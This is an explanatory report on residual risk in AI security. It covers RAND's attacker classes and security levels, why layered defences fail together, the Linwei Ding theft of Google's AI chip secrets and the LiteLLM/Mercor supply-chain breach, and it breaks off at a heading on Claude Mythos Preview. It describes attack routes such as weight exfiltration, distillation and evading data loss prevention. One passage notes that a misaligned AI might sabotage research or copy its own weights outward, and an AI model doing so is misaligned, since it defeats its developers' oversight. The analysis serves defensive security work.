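# Residual risk in AI security: why technical and contractual safeguards reduce data and model theft but cannot eliminate it

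## What is protected, by what layers, and what residual risk means

In information security, residual risk is the likelihood and size of the losses that could still occur after an organisation has put its controls in place. A control is any technical or contractual measure that makes a loss less likely or smaller, such as disk encryption or a confidentiality agreement. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use many controls to protect their models and the data around them, as do the firms that host those models or build products on them. These controls make theft much harder but not impossible, and a substantial part of the remaining risk would exist even if every control worked as designed.

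### Assets and kinds of loss

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives an economic reason for guarding them above other assets. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. Weights are also more practical to guard than most other assets, because the files are very large and few people need to read them directly.

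Training data are harder to restrict. Developers often scrape them from public websites or buy them from commercial aggregators, so other people hold much of the same material, though some of it may be private or licensed. Custom 

ers' data are the prompts, files and conversation records that people hand over when they use an AI service. If these data leak, much of the harm falls on the customer.

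Safeguards are also meant to protect technical know-how, the methods that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief may gain little from stolen know-how without the chips, data and engineers to build a working model, but one who has them can apply it to every model they build afterwards.

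An owner can lose control of these assets in four ways, and a control against one of them may do nothing about another.

Copying the weights out of a protected system without permission (exfiltration) is the hardest breach to undo. The thief then has a copy that the owner can't disable by changing passwords. According to RAND in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly in this way.

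Someone can copy a model's behaviour without access to its weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it is lawful in many uses but disputed when it goes against the provider's terms. The new model imitates the original, though it may not perform as well. Because the weights never leave the provider's systems, safeguards on the weights don't detect the copying.

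The data that can be copied includes training records, customers' files and documents that contain know-how. Size greatly affects how easily something can be copied. The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, while a customer list fits in an email and a training trick may fit in one spoken sentence.

In unauthorised use, a person with a stolen login runs the model on the owner's machines and takes only its answers. If someone notices the misuse, the owner can end it by cancelling the login.

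### The layers, and what each one does

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts controls by their effect. Preventative controls remove or reduce a weakness, deterrent controls discourage attackers, detective controls warn of attempted or successful attacks, and corrective controls offset the harm afterwards. Compensating controls make up for a weakness in another control. In the guide's example, a firm's poor passwords expose customers' financial records. Warning banners and the threat of prosecution are deterrent controls. Multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond the password, is preventative, and alerts on unexpected connections to the database are detective.

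Identity and access controls are usually the first layer. They tie each action to an account and give each account only the permissions that its owner's job requires. They mainly prevent unauthorized access, but later layers also use their logs for monitoring. Their weakness is that a valid credential works for anyone who presents it.

Encryption is also preventive, because a stolen disk or intercepted transfer is useless without the key. But a processor usually needs the weights in readable form to compute with them, so encryption doesn't usually protect them while they are in use. Confidential computing narrows that gap by running software in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about what software it runs and how it protects that software. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly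 agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production.

Network limits range from dividing a company's network into separate segments to an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. An egress limit falls between the two and caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. All of these are preventative controls, and the egress limit can also serve as a compensating control. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit industry task force, call for a physical bandwidth limit around the machines that hold the weights, to keep the weights in even if the other measures fail.

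Monitoring is meant to detect theft. Staff and software check the logs for unusual behaviour, and some organisations plant honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, though many of RAND's experts thought honeypots ineffective. An alarm prevents a loss only if someone acts on it before the copying is finished. Monitoring also deters theft, so RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors how they use the weights.

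Staff vetting is a preventative measure meant to keep unreliable people away from sensitive assets, and repeated checks add some deterrence. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, from baseline checks to verified interviews with the candidate and referees. They leave open whether a private company can vet well enough without government help. Vetting is also difficult because a loyal employee can unknowingly work for an enemy. RAND points out that a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can pose as anyone and will choose a story that suits the employee's convictions.

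Contracts such as confidentiality agreements, licences and terms of service discourage misconduct by attaching consequences to it, and they settle in advance who bears which loss. They do not make copying any harder. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement can still copy a file just as quickly, and a customer's promise not to distil a model leaves its answers just as usable for training. Contracts also apply only to those who agreed to them, so they do not bind outside hackers. In NIST's vocabulary, a contract is a deterrent, and it is also corrective when it obliges one party to pay the other. A contract can require a supplier to install technical controls, in which case the prevention comes from those controls.

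Contracts are still useful. RAND reports that having employees sign a statement about the consequences of a breach appears to increase compliance. It is also sensible to use a contract or an insurance policy to shift a loss to someone better able to bear it, but Quinn and colleagues note that some consequences, such as the loss of customers' trust, cannot be transferred.

Legal remedies are the last layer because they apply only after a theft. The threat of damages or prison deters people within a court's reach, and damages compensate for part of the loss. A judge can order a defendant to delete a stolen model but has no way to find the copies the defendant has passed on. The deterrent is weak against foreign intelligence services; RAND lists legal cover among the resources of the most capable attackers.

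### Inherent and residual risk

NIST treats risk as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it will occur. Its public glossary defines *inherent risk* as the risk to an organisation "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management", a definition taken from a standard text on enterprise risk management. In other words, inherent risk is the likelihood and size of loss if there were no controls.

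NIST's *residual risk* entry gives three definitions from different documents. Two are nearly the same and define it as the portion of risk remaining after security measures, or after controls and countermeasures, have been applied. The third is risk that remains "after risk responses have been documented and performed", which is broader because a response need not be a security measure. Quinn and colleagues list four possible responses to a risk: accept it, transfer part of it, mitigate it with controls, or avoid it. On the broad definition, an insurance policy or an indemnity clause reduces an organisation's residual risk without changing the chance of theft. This is one reason to consider the likelihood and size of a loss separately, since customers would want to know whether a company has made theft less likely or only reduced its own financial losses.

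Only avoidance eliminates a risk, and it requires giving something up. A company that never collects a customer's records cannot leak them, and nobody can steal weights that the developer has already published. RAND sets aside the case of published weights for this reason.

Inherent risk is hard to measure because almost no organisation operates without controls. When RAND's experts scored the feasibility of various attacks, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary, widely available protections. Their scores therefore describe risk that those protections have already reduced. A later section covers how to estimate the risk for a particular organisation.

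Even careful documents can confuse reducing a risk with removing it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to controls, accurately says that encrypting model weights and restricting access to them "helps reduce the risk" of copying. However, the fuller list in RAND's appendix says the same control "prevents" unauthorised access and replication.

### Attackers and security levels

How much risk remains depends on who is attacking. Much of the current vocabulary for this comes from the 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights, in nine categories. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. The list also includes distillation and the recovery of a model's parameters through queries,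 known as extraction.

RAND defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it, and each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely to thwart them |
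| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2: likely to thwart most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources and real access | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: likely to thwart them |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups | SL4: likely to thwart most standard operations |
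| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly thwart most |

SL1 and SL2 consist of good ordinary practice, applied without gaps. At SL3, a company must also defend against its own staff, so it restricts how even authorised people interact with the weights and sets up an insider-threat programme. At SL4, the critical protections rely on hardware instead of software. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except where the model is in production use. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and that nobody could yet defend a model connected to the internet against the most capable states.

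The definitions have remained stable since. RAND's June 2024 revision added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and extended an appendix. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes unchanged when they extended the scheme to technical know-how, with 44 attack routes and a parallel set of levels. The March 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues develops the top level, SL5, in detail. Its task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and has begun with the parts that take years, such as buildings and chips.

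The right-hand column describes no level as certain to stop its attacker. "Likely to thwart most" leaves a residual risk that some attacks will succeed, and at SL5 protection is described only as plausible. The experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against everyone, while others held that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

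### Why layers do not simply multiply

The usual argument for layered defence is arithmetical. Suppose three layers each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them and fail independently, so one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. An attempt then gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If there is also a 5% chance that one event defeats all three layers together, the probability that all three fail rises from 0.1% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%, which is some fifty times as high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and even a small chance of one can account for most of the total. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality, exposed to the same event, lowers the total only to 5.01%, while halving the chance of the shared event lowers it to 2.6%.

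The percentages are invented, but real examples of such events are easy to find. A single administrator account may be able to grant permissions, release decryption keys and switch off alerts. Anyone who takes over that account bypasses access control, encryption and monitoring at once, however good each of them is.

RAND asks for two "independent security layers" at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and a breach of any one counts as a failure of the whole system. Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to links between sites by requiring all traffic to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. The belief that layers are independent can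 still be wrong if they have a dependency no one has discovered.

Layers can also fail together even when no single event disables them all, because attackers differ in skill. If nine in ten attempts come from amateurs, whom every layer stops, and one in ten from experts, whom no layer stops, then each layer measured separately stops 90% of attempts. Three such layers in a row still let through 10%, because the same experts pass all three. A success rate measured across all attacks may therefore be a very poor guide to how well a layer stops skilled attackers.

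An intruder also doesn't have to go through every layer. RAND observes that its categories of attack often act as separate paths to the weights, and that extra spending on one does not make up for a gap in another. If eight paths each give an attacker a 0.1% chance of success and a ninth, perhaps a forgotten backup copy, gives 20%, an attacker who tries them all succeeds about 20.6% of the time. Blocking the first eight completely would lower that only to 20%.

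Repetition raises the figure again. At 0.1% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

### What no arrangement of layers removes

Better engineering can reduce common causes and close forgotten paths, but some risk would remain because any use of the asset creates risk.

Some people must have access to the model to train, repair and study it, and any permission that allows this work also allows some abuse. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. A software interface that lets researchers work with the weights without being able to extract them considerably eases the conflict between access and security. No such interface exists for know-how, which is in the researchers'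 heads. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated threats that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

A model must also answer queries to be useful, and each answer reveals something about the model. A provider cannot withhold that information from someone copying the model while giving it to paying customers whose questions look the same. Limiting the number of queries or making small random changes to the output makes copying slower and less exact, but limits or changes large enough to prevent copying would spoil the service for customers.

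Any defence is designed against an attacker with limited capabilities. Designing for SL3 means accepting, whether or not it is written down, that a determined intelligence service may get in. The attacker classes go up only to a billion dollars and a thousand people, and the analysis mostly concerns a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder for a company to protect in a country whose own intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

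Attackers adapt, and RAND assumes that some attack routes are still unknown to defenders. It adds that most of the advanced groups stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a record of detected attacks understates the threat. AI is also changing what a given attacker can do. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* revisited a set of hacking exercises that human participants had generally found hard even with AI assistance. An AI agent running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, since overtaken by newer ones, solved every exercise in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The exercises are easier than attacking a defended company, but RAND's lowest class of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend. If that sum now buys skills that used to belong to OC2 or OC3, a system built to SL1 carries more residual risk than it did in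 2024, even if the system itself hasn't changed. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, writes that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources.

Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat because it might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside systems. Many of the defences against states would also help against such a system, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

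## An authorised employee: the theft of Google's AI infrastructure secrets

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole company secrets by copying more than a thousand confidential files about its AI supercomputers to a personal account. His job gave him permission to read this kind of material, so he did not have to break into anything. Google had several layers of protection against such an insider (OC3 in RAND's scheme), and because the case went to trial, outsiders can see how each one performed.

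### What he took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). His main task was to improve the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips that Google buys from another company. His job gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them.

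Prosecutors sorted the stolen trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip: the specifications of its components, the design of the machines around it, and the software that manages them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software, and two covered the SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the charges concerned model weights. A competitor with these files could not run Google's Gemini model, but would have a head start on building the kind of computer that trains such models. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

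The known size of the theft grew during the case. The first indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024), put it at more than 500 files. By the trial, the figure was 1,255 documents, totalling about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors alleged that 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, contained trade secrets.

Ding was looking for other work at the time. The Wire China, a news site that covers China's economy, reported from the trial that he began writing to a recruiter in China in August 2020. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and on 21 May he made his first upload. In June, Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. The following winter he spent almost five months in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money while still employed by Google. By the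 end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for AI supercomputers.

### The controls, and how he got past them

Ding had signed an employment agreement and a code of conduct, promising to hold Google's information in strict confidence, to keep no copies when he left, and to take on no work that conflicted with Google's business. He never told Google about either Chinese company. He seems to have understood the terms well. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to brief the firm's engineers about Moma, Google's internal website, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that the requirements covered the documents but not what a person knew after leaving the job, according to messages that The Wire China quoted. He had uploaded nearly 600 documents by then.

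According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google also restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Google interpreted "related" very broadly. Even under a much stricter rule, Ding could have read the files about his own work.

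Google's safeguard most directly aimed at this kind of theft was a data loss prevention system, which monitors certain transfers into and out of the company's network. Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's documents into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said that this evaded the system. The likely reason is that a new PDF carries none of the labels or history that software can use to recognise a confidential document. The file names could still have revealed the contents, because many matched Google's internal code names for its most advanced AI chips, according to The Wire China.

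Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads, but nobody acted on this evidence for nineteen months after he began. Google's investigators found the uploads at the end of December 2023 by searching his network history.

Google also compared where an employee badged in with the network address from which they logged in, and a mismatch was supposed to alert the security team. It automatically limited network access for staff travelling in China. On 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in California while Ding was in China. If Ding used the network from a Chinese address on those days, the scans should have triggered that alert. Prosecutors described no such alert in the indictment, and Google learned of the scans weeks later from security video.

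Google's security staff did notice one set of uploads, around 2 December, when Ding copied 66 more files to a second personal account. Some of the files contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in China, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not appear to be in the office. Ding said that he had no other job and that he had saved the files as evidence of his work. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had permanently deleted all Google material in his possession, and closed the case.

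The statement was false. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft* (2026), Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing.

His own publicity exposed him. In late November he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. MiraclePlus published an account of the event that named him and mentioned his work at Google. Google received a tip about the presentation on 29 December, then cut off his access, locked his laptop and searched the logs. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

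### The legal remedy

| Date | Event | Full months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes his first upload | 0 |
| 8 December 2023 | Google interviews him and closes the case | 18 |
| 29 December 2023 | Google receives the tip and finds the earlier uploads | 19 |
| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts him on four counts of theft | 21 |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicts him on 14 counts | 44 |
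| 20 August 2026 | The judge acquits him on seven of them | 50 |
| 1 September 2026 | The judge sentences him | 51 |
| 19 October 2026 | The US government sanctions five Chinese entities | 52 |

The 14 counts were one charge of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of documents. For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that the theft would harm the owner. For economic espionage, which carries a heavier penalty, they must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one.

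Both charges require a trade secret, and information qualifies only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not, because so many people could open the files. They also argued that prosecutors were treating breaches of an employer's rules as crimes. The jury convicted him after three hours. A measure can be legally reasonable even if it fails, so the agreements, training and access rules that had not stopped Ding still supported the case against him.

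In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the espionage charges go to trial, but called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself, PYMNTS reported. After the verdict his main objection was timing. Ding made the uploads at issue between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. At a June 2026 hearing, covered by Courthouse News in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, Chhabria said he could hardly infer Ding's intent in April from what he did months later. Prosecutors pointed to the downloads of December 2023, by which time Ding had such contacts. Chhabria replied that the theft was already complete by then, and that prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as a theft.

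On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

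Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000.

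For comparison, another engineer, Anthony Levandowski, received 18 months for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme. He had pleaded guilty to one count and had to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

The October sanctions apply to Zhisuan and four entities in the MiraclePlus group, which had agreed to invest in Zhisuan for a 7% stake. They bar Americans from investing in these entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The US government first used this power in February 2026. It is useful because lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people who benefit from a theft are overseas, according to the law firm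 Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. Sanctions can make it harder for a company to raise American money, but they do not stop it from using a design it already has. Ding was appealing his conviction when the government announced the October sanctions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

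### How much the case deters

Craig Missakian, the US Attorney whose office brought the case, said the jury had delivered a clear message that such theft "will not go unpunished". Ding was punished more than four years after his first upload, and the restitution roughly equalled a year of the salary Rongshu had offered him. Someone who expects to launch a company with a stolen design may find these consequences acceptable.

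The chance of getting caught probably matters more than the sentence, so a more careful employee could find this case encouraging despite the conviction. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to investors under his own name. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases had similar features but were less blatant. If Ding had kept quiet in Beijing, Google would have been left with a closed investigation and a signed statement, and he would probably have been on the plane in January.

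Adams and Brown (2026) note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government. Ding's clumsiness made it harder to convict him of the more serious offence, although it also helped investigators catch him.

The threat of punishment had some effect on him. While raising funds in China, he told a colleague that he would not dare return to the United States for some time. He did return, but by then he had copied the files and was preparing to move to China for good. The threat seems to have influenced where he planned to live more than whether he stole. It may well have deterred other employees, but there is no way to count how many.

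### Proving a theft and recovering a secret

A conviction for theft does not require proof that anyone used the documents, and it does not establish where every copy is. The FBI seized Ding's devices and searched both of his accounts, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged trade secrets or even opened the files after uploading them. His lawyers told the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (The Next Web, 2026) therefore somewhat overstates the loss when it concludes that the material is "still gone" whichever law applies.

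Google still cannot be sure that the secrets are safe. The files were in an account that Ding could open from anywhere for nineteen months, and no search can rule out another copy. Some information may also have leaked in other forms. In August 2023 he uploaded a product video to his personal account and let anyone with the link view it, and a MiraclePlus executive watched it. According to prosecutors, the video showed Ding explaining Google's technology as if it were his own. He also remembers at least part of what he worked on. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it, and a court cannot restore that secrecy once it is lost.

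A civil suit can move faster than a prosecution. In August 2025, xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Early the next month, a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Such an order can limit the harm before a court has decided whether a theft took place. Ding's sentence, by contrast, came long after someone could have exploited the documents. But an order works only if the company notices the copying and the person is within the court's reach and obeys.

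### What tighter insider controls would cost

The most obvious remedy is to let fewer people read each document. Five of the seven categories of material that Ding took did not concern GPUs, the focus of his job, so limiting him to GPU documents might have kept much of it from him. But he also did some work on TPUs, and engineers who connect thousands of chips into one computer need to understand the neighbouring parts. With restricted access, an engineer fixing a fault must first find out which document is relevant, then ask for it and wait. Teams may also repeat work because they cannot see that others have already done it. RAND's experts disagreed over how few people should have access to weights, and the question is harder for design documents because far more people need them every day.

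Two-person approval, in which a second employee must agree before a sensitive action goes ahead, suits rare events such as copying a full set of weights, but it would be unworkable for reading documents. Even for exports, if 1,000 engineers each make two requests a week and each request takes ten minutes to review, the reviews use about 333 hours a week, the working time of eight people, not counting the engineers' wait. Approval also depends on colleagues who are willing to refuse, and the colleague who scanned Ding's badge did so simply because he asked.

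Faster detection slows research least, as long as the alerts are accurate. Ding's first batch contained 129 files, about a tenth of the final total. By the third monthly batch he had nearly half, including 55 of the 105 documents that prosecutors later called trade secrets. A review within a month could have prevented most of the loss, but a quarterly review would have come too late for about half of it. However, if a rule wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 160,000 people each month, investigators would have 160 innocent employees to clear and might come to accept plausible explanations quickly. Blocking uploads to personal accounts from work laptops would reduce the number of alerts while barely slowing research, though an employee could still photograph the screen.

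Google could have searched its existing logs before interviewing Ding, which would not have slowed any engineer down. Instead, when Google was alerted in early December, its investigators asked him what he had taken and accepted his written answer. Google searched the logs three weeks later and found the earlier uploads. Searching them before the interview would have exposed him before he downloaded the files to his own computer, although by then he had held copies in his cloud account for more than a year.

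## A chain of suppliers: LiteLLM, Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, hackers hid password-stealing code in LiteLLM, a popular piece of free software. Mercor, one of the companies that installed it, held confidential information about how several AI developers train their models. According to Bloomberg, material from Mercor then helped a group of outsiders find and use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The sequence took two weeks. Google had employed Linwei Ding and could search its own logs of what he did, but Anthropic did not run the companies where this chain began. Mercor, in turn, had not written the software that let the attackers in.

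The first step in the chain is well documented, Mercor has confirmed only part of the second, and the account of the third comes largely from one anonymous source.

### The poisoned library

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection of free software. A machine that runs LiteLLM normally holds keys to paid AI services, and often keys to many other systems.

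The attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for weaknesses. A criminal group known as TeamPCP had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated build system fetched and ran whichever version was newest. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the build system also kept the passwords for publishing LiteLLM permanently in an environment that every step shared, so the altered scanner could read them. On 24 March the attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process.

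The hidden code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys that give access to other machines, then sent them to a web domain that looked like LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In the second version, the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Some victims had never chosen to install the library. The security company SOCRadar (2026) lists several AI tools that depend on LiteLLM and could install it automatically.

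Dholakia and Jaff put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and press reports repeated that figure. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is more plausible because, at the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce at most 68,000 downloads of a malicious version.

Users noticed the code partly by luck, because a bug made it start copies of itself endlessly until the machine crashed. Trend Micro argues that a better-written version would still be collecting passwords unnoticed. The first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload.

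Estimates of the damage came in August. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though the headline states this as fact. Corgea (2026) cautions that the data do not show LiteLLM alone was responsible, because TeamPCP had been collecting credentials since it compromised Trivy five days before the LiteLLM attack. The security company StepSecurity counted 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organisations over those five days.

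Later that month, Australian police charged two men from Perth, aged 21 and 23, who they allege were principal participants in TeamPCP (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. In early April 2026 it confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" that the LiteLLM attack had affected, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that said it had Mercor's data.

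| | What Mercor has said | What the hackers, lawsuits or press add |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | It used LiteLLM, and the attack affected it | The attackers used stolen credentials to move through its systems |
| Personal data | The incident affected its experts' personal information | Names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people |
| Amount | Its April statement gave no figure | Up to 4 terabytes |
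| AI developers' secrets | Its April statement did not mention them | Rules for selecting and labelling data, and training strategies, may have leaked |

Mercor confirmed the breach of personal data in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June, after it had finished its investigation. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which describes Trivy instead. A separate notice on Mercor's website said that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data of clients and customers, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This does not confirm that the AI developers' training methods leaked.

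The 4-terabyte figure is best treated as a claim by Lapsus$. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but they don't establish how much. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) states that Mercor found that the breach had exposed about 4 terabytes, but it attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers, and a complaint that repeats a figure from a leak site does not independently confirm it.

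The total is also a poor measure of the harm to AI developers. About three quarters of the claimed data was recorded interviews and identity documents, and most of the rest was Mercor's own source code. Instructions for experts on how to grade a model's answers might take up only a few megabytes and be worth more to a competitor than all the recorded interviews.

It is still unclear how the data passed from the people who poisoned LiteLLM to the people who tried to sell it. Researchers at the security company Wiz, whom Nolan cites second-hand, believe TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$.

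### How the customers and workers responded

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely and made no public statement. OpenAI said it was investigating but continued its current projects. In early April, according to The Next Web, Anthropic had not commented publicly on its own exposure and Google was assessing the breach.

Meta's pause was the strongest response. Pausing work keeps new material away from a supplier that may still have intruders in its systems. It also puts commercial pressure on the supplier, especially when a few large customers provide most of its income, but it does not recover material that has already leaked.

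People whose records Mercor held filed the lawsuits. On 1 April, Lisa Gill sued in federal court in California on behalf of more than 40,000 people, alleging that Mercor had failed to maintain basic protections, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven proposed class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that the claims include negligence, breach of implied contract and unjust enrichment. Some of the dispute is about Mercor collecting the data at all, as the title of Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026) indicates. The same intrusion would have exposed less if Mercor had kept fewer interviews and passports.

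### The route to Claude Mythos Preview

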